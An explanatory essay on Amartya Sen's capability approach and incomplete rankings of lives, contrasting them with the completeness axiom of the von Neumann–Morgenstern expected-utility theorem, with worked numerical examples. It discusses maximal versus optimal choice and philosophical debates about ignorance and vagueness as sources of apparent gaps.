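# Incomplete capability rankings and the completeness that expected-utility maximizers require

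## Capabilities, rankings and what an expected-utility maximizer needs

The capability approach is a framework for assessing people's well-being by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed its central idea at the end of the 1970s, and the United Nations Development Programme later adopted it as an alternative to measuring progress by national income. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

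Sen holds that people can often rank lives only partially, because for some pairs, neither life is better and the two are not equally good. But an expected-utility maximizer, as usually defined, has a ranking with no such pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists "incommensurable goods" among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Sen's partly ranked lives are an example of incommensurable goods.

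### Functionings and capability sets

A bicycle is a resource, and riding it to work is what Sen calls a functioning, which is something a person manages to do or be. Being well nourished and taking part in public life are also functionings. Whether a bicycle makes its owner mobile depends on the owner's body, the roads and local custom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that a person without legs may own the same bicycle, and even find it delightful, but still lack transportation.

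Suppose the commuter could also walk or take the bus. If she cycles, she keeps fit and gets home in time for a town meeting; if she takes the bus, she can read on the way but misses the meeting. Her capability set is all the combinations of functionings that she could actually achieve. *The Concept of Development* (Sen, 1988) formally defines it as the set of lists a person can choose from, where each list has one entry for each functioning. *What Is the Capability Approach?* (Gasper, 2006) compares this set of possible lives to its nearest equivalent in microeconomics, the set of all the baskets of goods a shopper can afford.

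The word "actually" in the definition excludes options that a person has in law but cannot use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but no means of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Voting is outside her capability set. The combinations a person passes up also matter. Someone who fasts may be in the same physical state as someone who starves, but the one who fasts could have eaten, and Sen counts that as a difference in how well the two lives are going.

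### Why Sen does not judge by income or satisfaction

Income is a means, and people differ in what they can do with it. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor men. The less poor man buys and eats more food, but he is more undernourished because he has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that this man does not have the higher standard of living. A country with a higher average income can likewise have a lower life expectancy. In 1984, according to the World Bank figures that Sen uses, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years, and Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Sen acknowledges that these differences have several causes, since average income also hides how unequally a country distributes it. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that income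 per head measures how well people live.

Felt satisfaction fails for a different reason: people adjust to what they can get. Sen describes a person who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or custom has taught to be content. Judging this person's standard of living to be good because they are content would ignore how they actually live.

*Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) gives the earliest version of the argument, which uses a single case to test both measures, goods and happiness. A disabled man has the same goods as everybody else and, because of his sunny temperament, is just as happy. Helping him to move about would be expensive and would add little to his happiness. Neither measure shows a disadvantage, so anyone who still thinks he has a claim to help must be counting something else. Sen proposes counting what the man is able to do, with happiness included as one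 valuable functioning among others.

The argument for capability works largely by elimination, which Gasper notes is a weakness because objections to income and satisfaction don't rule out equally good objections to capability. For the question of ranking, though, it is enough that a life contains several valuable functionings that nobody has yet added up.

### Rankings, ties and gaps

Suppose that only two functionings matter, being well nourished and taking part in public life, and that three lives score as follows on them: A = (4, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 1). A has more nourishment than C and just as much public life, so A is better than C whatever positive weight each functioning gets. B is better than C for the same kind of reason. One life dominates another when it is at least as good in every functioning and better in at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is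 ahead on nourishment and B on public life. Sen would go further than dominance by ranking one life above another whenever every reasonable way of weighting the functionings agrees, but this can still leave some pairs unranked.

Decision theorists define a ranking by one relation, "at least as good as". A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. It is complete if, for any two options X and Y, X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X.

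The other comparisons are defined in terms of "at least as good as". X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked and the ranking is incomplete.

An unranked pair is not a tie, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. A small improvement to one option shows the difference. Suppose A's nourishment score rises from 4 to 4.1, and call the result A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, because it is better than A. But A+ does not dominate B, which still has more public life. Under dominance, then, A and B are unranked rather than equally good, and so are A+ and B. A small improvement that leaves the pair unranked is called a sweetening.

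A reasonable person's ranking may not need to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Completeness is more plausible when the options are all of one sort, such as investment portfolios. Its plausibility also depends on what a preference is. Some economists define preference as a disposition to choose, and completeness then follows because a person faced with two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers define it as a judgment that one option is better, and a person may choose between two options without making that judgment.

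### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

If a ranking of a finite set of options is complete and transitive, one can assign numbers so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. If it lacks either property, one cannot. These numbers form a utility function, but they record only the order of the options, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. A gamble with an even chance of each option in the first pair has an average utility of 3, and the same gamble over the second pair has an average of 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of the four options but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison.

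The theory uses lotteries to get numbers that can be averaged. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The traveller then compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam. Bangkok is better when the chance of Cardiff is tiny, but the lottery is better when Cardiff is nearly certain. If the two options are equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

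The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in work they published in the 1940s, established when this procedure succeeds for a whole ranking of lotteries. Write u(x) for the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a ranking of lotteries can be represented by expected utility if and only if it satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Being represented this way means there is a function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

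Completeness gives every lottery a position relative to every other, and transitivity makes those positions form a single line with no cycles.

Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking as probabilities change. *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, states the axiom as follows: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. (Other versions agree with this one here but differ from it when the ranking is incomplete.) A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but would accept no risk of death, however small, to go there instead, breaks the axiom. The gamble on Cardiff is better than Bangkok if it carries no risk of death and worse if it carries any, so it is never exactly as good. Continuity provides a common scale, on which every outcome can be measured by a chance of something better.

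Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok must also rank a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam above a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Both tosses give Amsterdam on tails, so only the result on heads should matter. Independence makes it possible to calculate a lottery's utility from the utilities of its prizes, because it allows the traveller to replace any prize in the lottery with something equally good.

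For example, the traveller can compare two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and the second gives a 2/5 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so the first lottery is as good as a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Since 2/5 is more than 3/8, the second lottery is better. Expected utility gives the same answer. With Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, the first lottery scores 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375 and the second scores 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 0 = 0.4. Changing the scale doesn't change the ranking. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, then Bangkok is 4 and the lotteries score 2.5 and 2.6.

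This example relied on completeness when the traveller found a chance of Cardiff that made the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. Another traveller might rank the lottery below Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is under 0.6, above Bangkok when it is over 0.8, and have no ranking between the two when it is in between. Every chance in that middle range is then a candidate for Bangkok's utility, and the ranking gives no reason to pick one over another.

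### Why one number per outcome leaves no room for a gap

The theorem holds in both directions, so anyone who maximizes the expected value of one utility function has a complete ranking. This is because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Option A is better than option B if u(A) is larger than u(B), worse if it is smaller, and equally good if they are the same, so no two options are unranked.

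Suppose the value of each of the lives A, B and C is r times its first score plus its second, where r is how much a unit of nourishment counts relative to a unit of public life. With r at 1/2, A is worth 3, B 2.5 and C 1.5. With r at 1/5, A is worth 1.8, B 2.2 and C 1.2. Both functions put C last, as dominance requires, but the first ranks A above B and the second ranks B above A. Setting r to 1/3 makes A and B equal at 7/3, but A+ then scores slightly more than 7/3 and beats B, which dominance does not support. A single function can respect every comparison in a partial ranking, but only by adding others. Several functions together could represent the gap between A and B, since they can disagree, but an agent that uses several is no longer the maximizer that the theorem describes.

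### Two senses of utility

Much of Sen's criticism of "utility" doesn't apply to this theorem, because that criticism concerns utility as a person's wellbeing, or some ingredient of it such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desire. In the theorem, utility is a number that is higher for whatever the agent ranks higher, on whatever grounds.

Sen distinguishes two uses much like these within welfare economics, and gives a case in which they conflict. A person's tastes stay the same over two years, and in both years she ranks the second year's basket of goods above the first year's. But she enjoyed everything more in the first year. The first-year basket might give her 8 units of enjoyment in the first year and 4 in the second, while the second-year basket would give her 10 and 5. She is better off in the second year by her own ranking of the baskets, even though her actual enjoyment has fallen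 from 8 to 5.

People also make choices for reasons other than their own wellbeing, such as the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great-aunt. Sen objects that an economist who infers people's wellbeing from their choices confuses choosing with benefiting. The utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem do not justify that inference either. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and so have the same utilities on the scale from 0 to 1, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

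So Sen's argument against measuring a life by satisfaction is compatible with expected utility as such. Someone could rank lives entirely by functionings, give happiness no special weight, and still maximize expected utility, provided that the ranking met the four axioms. The conflict arises when utility is understood as a record of preference, because a ranking by functionings may leave some pairs of lives unranked, and a utility function cannot represent such a ranking. This leaves open whether an expected-utility maximizer can act on a partial ranking, and what is lost if someone fills in the gaps so that it can.

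## Sen's view: rank what the reasons support and choose an option that nothing beats

Sen thinks a ranking should contain every comparison that people have good reason to make, and no others. A person using such a ranking can choose any option as long as no available option is better. The chosen option need not be at least as good as all the others, as an expected-utility maximizer requires.

### From dominance to a range of weights

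Dominance is the safest basis for ranking lives because it doesn't require weighing one functioning against another, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a life that is far behind another on nine functionings and slightly ahead on the tenth is not dominated by it. Sen ranks more pairs by using whatever people agree on about the weights, even when they cannot agree on a single set.

Sen's example comes from a passage in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) that *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas* (Bellanca and Biggeri 2013) quotes. People disagree about whether a unit of x should count for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5 as much as a unit of y, but they agree that the weight is at least 1/5 and at most 1/2. One option has one unit of x and two of y, written (1, 2), and another has two of x and one of y, written (2, 1). Neither dominates the other. At a weight of 1/2, (1, 2) is worth 2.5 and (2, 1)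 is worth 2. At 1/5, they are worth 2.2 and 1.4. For any weight r, (1, 2) is ahead by 1 − r, which is positive whenever r is below 1. So everyone in the dispute can agree that (1, 2) is better without giving up their own weight.

Under this intersection approach, one life ranks above another only when every reasonable set of weights agrees. Each set of weights produces a ranking, which can be written as a list of pairs of the form "X is at least as good as Y". The approach keeps only the pairs that appear on every list, which set theory calls the intersection. If every set of positive weights counts as reasonable, the result is dominance again, and if only one set does, the ranking is complete. Sen leaves the choice of which weights count as reasonable to each person's own reasoning for personal judgments and to public discussion for social ones.

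The same range of weights applies to the lives from the previous section, where the first score is for nourishment and the second is for public life. B corresponds to (1, 2) in Sen's example. A fourth life, D, has middling scores on both functionings.

| Life | Scores | Value at r = 1/5 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/3 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
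| C | (1, 1) | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| D | (2, 1.55) | 1.95 | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.55 |

A is worth 4r + 1 and B is worth r + 2, so A is worth more when r is above 1/3 and B is worth more when r is below it. Since 1/3 lies inside the range, A and B are unranked. D is unranked with both of them, because its order with A reverses at r = 0.275 and its order with B reverses at r = 0.45. A, B and D all dominate C.

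A narrower range of weights would rank more pairs. Bellanca and Biggeri report that Sen showed in his early work that the ranking usually becomes complete well before the range shrinks to a single weight. For example, if people came to agree that r is between 0.35 and 0.44, the four lives would be completely ranked in the order A, B, D, C, although people would still disagree about r. But this depends on having a short list of lives. If any combination of scores is possible, any two different weights rank some pair of lives in opposite ways, so only a single weight removes every gap.

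### Sets of lives and different kinds of need

So far the comparison has been between lives that people actually lead. Sen also wants to compare what people are able to do, which requires ranking capability sets, each containing many possible lives. A set that includes everything in another set offers at least as much, but in most pairs neither set includes the other.

Gaps in the ranking of lives carry over to the ranking of sets. If one person can have A or C and another can have B or C, ranking their sets is no easier than ranking A and B. The ranking of sets can also have gaps where the ranking of lives has none. Suppose that one person can only live B, while another can choose between (2, 1) and C. Under Sen's weights, B is better than either of those, so the first person will have the better life, but only the second person has a choice. Sen cannot ignore that choice, because he thinks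 fasting differs from starving partly in that the person fasting has the option of eating. Yet it is not obvious how much extra choice would make up for a worse life.

Gotoh (2007), in *A Note on Capability Comparison and Social Evaluation*, finds further gaps in comparisons between people whose disadvantages differ in kind. Some have suffered a historical wrong, such as colonial exploitation. Others have extra needs because of a disability, their age or raising a child alone, and others fall below an acceptable minimum for no identifiable reason. A survivor of the atomic bomb who has given her life to bearing witness might need an air ticket to a congress in New York, which would not usually count as a basic need for other people. Gotoh considers a complete comparison across these groups inappropriate as well as difficult, because each kind of disadvantage calls for a different kind of justice.

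Gotoh then proposes a less demanding rule than Sen's for combining the separate evaluations. One policy ranks above another if at least one group's evaluation ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. The intersection approach requires every evaluation to support a comparison, so a gap in any one of them blocks it, whereas under Gotoh's rule a gap counts neither for nor against. The two rules differ only when some of the evaluations are incomplete, and the weighted rankings of A, B, C and D are all complete.

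### Gaps that remain after reasoning

A person can think a choice through and still be unable to rank the options. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Ashraf, a committed opponent of terrorism in West Asia. A terrorist group has threatened to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf and his allies can prevent only one of these. After thinking about it as hard as he can, he may be unable to conclude either that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand people, or that saving the people is at least as good as saving Nineveh. He can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would let Nineveh be destroyed if that prevented the destruction of the whole of Syria.

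Many readers will think that a thousand lives obviously matter more than any city, but they can lower the number of victims until the answer stops being obvious. If the two losses were then exactly equally bad, one more victim would make the deaths the worse loss, and it would be strange if so small a change decided the question. This is the sweetening test from the previous section, and it suggests that some gap exists even for people who reject Sen's numbers.

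Sen calls this kind of gap assertive because the person asserts it as a conclusion. He stresses that every question about the pair has an answer. It is false that x is at least as good as y, and also false that y is at least as good as x. Anyone who insists that one of the two must be true needs to give a reason. Sen does not accept that it would make decisions easier as a reason, because this assumes that people need a complete ranking in order to decide.

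Other gaps are tentative because the person may lack information or may not have finished working out what the available information implies. In an example of Sen's that Bellanca and Biggeri quote, a woman compares a medical operation with a trip abroad, and what she knows about her health may settle which matters more to her. Sen adds that people do not automatically know everything that follows from what they already know, since mathematical puzzles would be easy if they did.

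It can be hard to tell whether a gap is tentative or assertive, because the arithmetic is the same. The gap between A and B is tentative if the range from 1/5 to 1/2 reflects a public discussion that is still going on. It is assertive if the range reflects a settled view that no weight in it has better support than the others. Only the assertive reading fundamentally conflicts with expected utility theory, because a tentative gap is compatible with there being a complete ranking that nobody has found yet.

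Ashraf cannot rank his two options because his reasons, taken together, do not put either one ahead. Philosophers often explain unranked pairs by saying that the goods involved have no common unit of measurement, but Sen thinks this is a mistake. Most choices people make are between things that differ in kind. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples, for example, can easily choose between them without a common unit.

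### Maximal and optimal options

A person may have to act before the judging is over, or after it has ended with a gap. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability" and argues that the theory of choice should make room for it. He does so by separating two ideas that coincide when a ranking is complete. For a set S of available options:

- an option x in S is optimal if x is at least as good as every option in S;
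- an option x in S is maximal if no option in S is better than x.

In the set {A, B, C}, C is not maximal, because A and B are both better. A and B are maximal, because nothing in the set is better than either of them. But neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. The set therefore has no optimal option, even though the ranking rules out C.

Every optimal option is maximal, because if x is at least as good as everything available, nothing available can be better than x. Every maximal option is also optimal if the ranking is transitive and at least one optimal option exists. Suppose x is optimal and m is maximal. Then x is at least as good as m, but x is not better than m because m is maximal, so m must be at least as good as x. Since x is at least as good as everything in the set, transitivity implies that m is too, so m is optimal. A person who chooses a maximal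 option will therefore get the best option when there is one, or an option exactly as good.

A maximal option is also much easier to guarantee than an optimal one. One can start with any option in a finite set and keep moving to a better one for as long as there is one. If the ranking has no cycles, in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first, this search never returns to an option it has left, so it must end at an option that nothing beats. Gray notes in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of university lecture slides, that the absence of cycles guarantees a maximal option whether or not the ranking is complete, but guarantees an optimal one only if it is complete.

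Sen's rule therefore does not require transitivity. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, discusses a weaker condition due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Roughly, it forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a "better than". A ranking that puts x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked can meet this condition, although it is not transitive. The two conditions are equivalent for a complete ranking.

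Sen uses the story of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved to death between two haystacks, to show why someone should accept an option that is maximal but not optimal. In the usual version, the donkey considers the haystacks equally good. Sen finds that version less interesting because both haystacks are optimal and the donkey loses nothing by picking either. In his version, the donkey cannot rank them, perhaps because one is bigger and the other fresher. No option is then optimal, but either haystack is better than starving, so both are maximal and starving is not. Sen concludes that it would be foolish for the donkey to wait for an optimal option.

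### What happens when the menu changes

Economists often require a person's choices from different menus to be consistent with one another. Sen's rule meets some of these requirements. If an option is acceptable in a large menu, it remains acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it, since removing options cannot introduce one that beats it. An option that is acceptable in each of two menus is also acceptable in the menu that combines them.

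But Sen's view violates another common requirement, which he named property β. Under this property, if two options are both acceptable in a set, then when the set grows, either both remain acceptable or neither does. Both lives are acceptable in the set {A, B}. If we add A+ = (4.1, 1), A is no longer acceptable, because A+ is better than A. B remains acceptable, because the ranking of A+ and B reverses at r ≈ 0.32, so A+ is not better than B.

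There seems to be nothing irrational about this. A dropped out because something better than A became available, and nothing better than B did. If A and B had been equally good, A+ would have beaten them both, so this pattern is also how an observer could tell a gap from a tie by watching what someone is willing to choose. Insisting on β would amount to insisting on completeness. A person who always finds something acceptable, and whose choices from finite sets satisfy both β and the requirement about smaller sets, chooses exactly as if from a complete and transitive ranking. (Sen also shows that treating every gap as a tie would produce the same choices as his rule, but the ranking that results here is not transitive.)

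Life D raises a more serious doubt. It is maximal in {A, B, D}, because neither A nor B is better than D at every weight in the range. Yet D does not rank first at any weight, because B is ahead of it whenever r is below 0.45 and A is ahead of it whenever r is above 0.275. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that excludes options like D, which here leaves A and B. As Jitendranath (2024) explains in *Optimization and Beyond*, Levi's rule allows an option only if it is optimal according to at least one permissible way of valuing the options, where any mixture of permissible ways is also permissible.

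Sen's rule cannot exclude D because it compares options two at a time, and neither A nor B beats D in such a comparison. Someone who chooses D can be sure that a better life was available whichever weight is right, but they cannot say which one, so there is no particular option they should have chosen instead. Whether that is a good enough defence depends partly on whether one of the weights is correct. If one is and nobody knows which, D is hard to defend, because however a person spreads their confidence over the weights, D's average value is its value at the average weight, where A or B is better. If none is correct, the case for D rests on the pairwise comparisons alone.

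### Injustices that people can rank without a full ordering

Sen's best argument that partial rankings are enough comes from politics. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery. They did not first have to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like, and Sen supposes that they would not have. Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft, but both could rank a world without slavery above a world with it. Sen thinks people can agree in the same way about famine, preventable epidemics and widespread undernourishment. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he compares this to preferring a Van Gogh to a Picasso, which doesn't require identifying the most perfect picture in the world.

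Sen's main opponent here is the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls's principles are supposed to determine which institutions are just, and the later stages of his theory take those institutions as given. Sen objects that even impartial people may give different weights to economic equality and personal liberty. There may then be no single set of principles for them to choose, and the later stages cannot begin. People who disagree in this way can still share a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which their weightings agree. In the running example, people who now live C would be better off with either A or B, and those who favour A can agree with those who favour B on leaving C.

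This shows that much reform does not have to wait for a complete ranking, but it shows less about how to spend a limited budget. Ending a famine is better than letting it continue, and preventing an epidemic is better than letting it spread, but a government that can afford only one has to compare the two. An incomplete ranking may well not settle that comparison. Sen accepts that his approach leaves more unranked than Rawls's would, and he does not regard this as a fault. It leaves more unranked partly because he judges how people's lives actually go, which depends on their behaviour as well as their institutions.

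### Is there any reason to pick one maximal option over another?

Suppose someone has ruled out C and still has to choose between A and B. Sen says either will do. He grants that the person cannot settle the choice by reasoning alone, but he sees no reason to regret that latitude.

Jitendranath argues that in such a case the person has no rationally justified choice, and calls any situation like this a hard choice. In his example, *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard tells a prisoner to choose which one of her two children will live. Neither outcome seems better than the other, and if they are unranked, both are maximal. Sophie would then be justified in picking either child under Sen's rule. Jitendranath thinks this is so far from how the situation strikes us that it counts against the rule.

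There is also a formal argument, based on three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that hard choices exist. The second is Sen's rule, which implies that a choice is not hard if some option is maximal. The third is that adding a new option to a set does not create a hard choice if the original choice was not hard and neither is the choice between the option picked and the new one. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis, and who can decide between tuberculosis and COVID-19, does not face a hard choice just because a nurse mentions COVID-19.

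Under Sen's rule, a choice from one or two options is never hard, because such a set always has a maximal option. Two options cannot each be better than the other. Any larger finite set can be built by adding options one at a time, and by the claim about newcomers, the choice never becomes hard. So hard choices do not exist, which contradicts the first claim. Jitendranath concludes that we should give up Sen's rule.

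The argument is valid, but it is a weaker objection to Sen than it appears. If a ranking has no cycles, every finite set has a maximal option, so Sen's rule excludes hard choices even without the claim about newcomers. Sen and Jitendranath simply disagree about whether hard choices, meaning choices with no justified answer, exist. Sen counts a choice as justified when no option is better, while Jitendranath wants it to be at least as good as the alternatives. Sen can therefore say that Sophie's situation is terrible, and that nothing favours one child over the other, without saying that she acts unjustifiably whichever child she saves.

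*Sophie's Choice* does not obviously favour the stricter standard. Suppose Sophie judges the two outcomes exactly equally good. Both are then optimal, and Jitendranath accepts that a choice is not hard when an optimal option exists. Yet her position would be just as dreadful, and she would have no more reason than before to name one child. Bellanca and Biggeri describe a milder case from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli. A mother has twin daughters with equal musical talent and can afford lessons for only one. The options involve equal amounts of the same value, yet tossing a coin seems to her unfair and senseless. If reasons can fail to settle a choice between equally good options, then failing to settle a choice between unranked ones is not a defect peculiar to incomplete rankings.

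Jitendranath also disputes Sen's reading of Buridan's ass. Jitendranath argues that once the donkey takes into account that hesitating means starving, it has a reason to treat the haystacks alike, which makes them equally good and therefore both optimal. But the threat of starvation is a reason to prefer either haystack to nothing, and has no bearing on how a bigger haystack compares with a fresher one. If the threat had made them equally good, adding a handful of hay to the bigger stack would make it the better choice, yet the donkey would still be unable to compare size with freshness.

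Jitendranath does permit arbitrary picking when a ranking runs in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. Every option in the circle is worse than another one in it. It is hard to see why arbitrary picking should be justified there but not between A and B, where nothing available is better than either. Jitendranath's defence relies on a further condition on choice: if x is acceptable in a set, and y is acceptable in a choice between x and y, then y is acceptable when added to the set. The sweetened life is a counterexample for anyone who follows Sen. B is acceptable in {A+, B}, and A is acceptable in {A, B}, but A is not acceptable in {A+, A, B} because A+ is better than A.

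Bellanca and Biggeri object instead that Sen's donkey faces too easy a choice. In another version of the story, the animal is so exhausted that it will die of thirst if it goes to the oats and of hunger if it goes to the water, so picking at random will not save it. They think many of people's most important choices are closer to this, because each option means giving up something essential and the decision partly determines who the person becomes. Someone in that position wants to make sense of the choice afterwards, so being free to take either option doesn't help much. This seems right about how such choices feel, but it gives no reason to think that one of the options was better. On Sen's view, a person can still commit to A or to B and come to value what they chose, as long as they do not claim that the ranking required it.

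A more practical worry is that people who feel free to pick will stop inquiring too soon. Jitendranath gives the example of a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who could not rank prescribing chloroquine against not prescribing it. The evidence of benefit was inconclusive, and some studies had reported fatal heart problems. If more information could make the options rankable, the doctor should look for it rather than treat them as equally good. Sen would agree that the doctor should look, since he says that he is not excusing anyone from trying to rank what they can. But he calls it an evasion to advise finding out more when the decision is due now. The doctor's patient is already ill, so waiting for trial results means choosing not to prescribe.

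## The view that apparent gaps are ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

Sen's rule lets a person choose either A or B because neither life is better. This assumes that the gap in the ranking is real, which some philosophers deny. They agree that people often fail to rank two lives, but they attribute this to ignorance, to the vagueness of the word "better", or to a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. An expected-utility maximizer cannot represent a gap, but it might be able to handle some of these alternatives.

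### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for gaps has three premises, drawn from the sweetening test. As before, A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 2). The third option, B+ = (1, 2.1), is B with slightly more public life.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than A.

The second and third premises together rule out a tie between A and B, and the first rules out either being better.

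Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace versions of this argument that concern preferences back to the 1950s. In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz made it a test for gaps in value. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of a choice between a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. Many people would say neither is better, and a nicer meal on the flight to Reykjavik would not change their minds.

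The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. The second premise is hard to reject because B+ dominates B. Sen's range of weights supports the other two only if we deny a comparison whenever reasonable weights disagree about it. They disagree here because the ranking of A and B reverses at r = 1/3, and B+ is better than A only when r is below about 0.367. At any single weight, the first or the third premise is false. When r is 0.4, A is better than B by 2.6 to 2.4, so the first premise fails. When r is 1/3, A and B are equally good, but B+ is better than A, so the third premise fails.

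### Ignorance

On the epistemic reading, one weight is correct and people don't know which. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) calls people who hold this view epistemicists and cites the philosopher Donald Regan as an example. If the correct weight is 0.35, then A is worth 2.4, B is worth 2.35 and B+ is worth 2.45. On this view, the small improvement does move B from below A to above it, and people deny this only because they don't know where the ranking changes.

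Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance explains every case, because no amount of study or expert advice seems to settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. But epistemicists already accept that the answer may be impossible to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang has a better objection in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter of the same book. She finds it hard to believe that for any two very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one better than the other. The same doubt applies to lives scored on functionings. Sen gets his weights from people's reasoning and public discussion. Neither seems precise enough to make a weight of 0.35 correct and 0.36 wrong, so an epistemicist needs some other source for the correct weight.

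If the epistemic reading is right, an expected-utility maximizer can handle r like any other unknown quantity, by assigning probabilities to the possible weights and choosing the life with the highest average value. If it spreads its confidence evenly from 1/5 to 1/2, the average weight is 0.35, so it will choose A over B.

Sen's rule is more permissive, since it would also allow B. Sen accepts expected values for handling uncertainty about consequences if the probabilities are reliable and the method's axioms are acceptable. So if the gap between A and B were only ignorance, and the probabilities were reliable, he would have little reason to object to the maximizer's choice, though he would object to inventing the probabilities.

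### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome thinks there is no hidden fact about which life is better. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". A reddish orange is clearly less red than pure red and clearly redder than a bluish purple. For some colours between red and purple, it is unclear whether they are redder than the orange, and further inspection would not settle it.

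Broome uses a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. In the running example, each weight r from 1/5 to 1/2 could be a sharpening of "better". "B+ is better than B" is then definitely true. "A is better than B", which Sen would call false, is indeterminate because it is true when r is above 1/3 and false otherwise.

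On every sharpening, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. So it is definitely true that one or the other holds, though neither is definitely true by itself, which makes the ranking complete but indeterminate. The small-improvement argument fails because its first premise is true only when r is exactly 1/3 and its third only when r is about 0.367 or more, so no sharpening makes both true.

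Some philosophers use vagueness only to resist the argument. Andersson and Herlitz count Johan Gustafsson among those who hold that the argument does not establish its conclusion, because the comparisons may be vague, and that we should therefore be slow to accept any new kind of comparison. This position is easier to defend than Broome's because it doesn't require showing that every apparent gap is vagueness.

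A maximizer can respond to vagueness by adopting one sharpening, such as r = 0.4, and using it throughout. Its ranking will then agree with every definite comparison. But it could equally have adopted r = 0.3, which puts B ahead of A, and the meaning of "better" does not determine which to use. It also cannot assign probabilities to the weights, as it could under ignorance, because there is no correct weight to be uncertain about.

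### Broome's case against clear gaps

Almost everyone agrees that "better" is vague to some extent. Broome makes the stronger claim that there are no clear gaps, meaning pairs of options for which it is definitely true that neither is better and they are not equally good. He calls a clear gap "hard incommensurateness" and the vague kind "soft".

His original argument concerned the edges of a gap. Suppose it is unclear whether the lowest reasonable weight is 1/5 or 1/4, and compare A with a life E = (1, 1.65). If the lowest weight is 1/4, A is better than E at every reasonable weight. If it is 1/5, the two are unranked, because E scores 1.85 and A scores 1.8 at that weight. So it is clear that E is not better than A, but unclear whether A is better than E.

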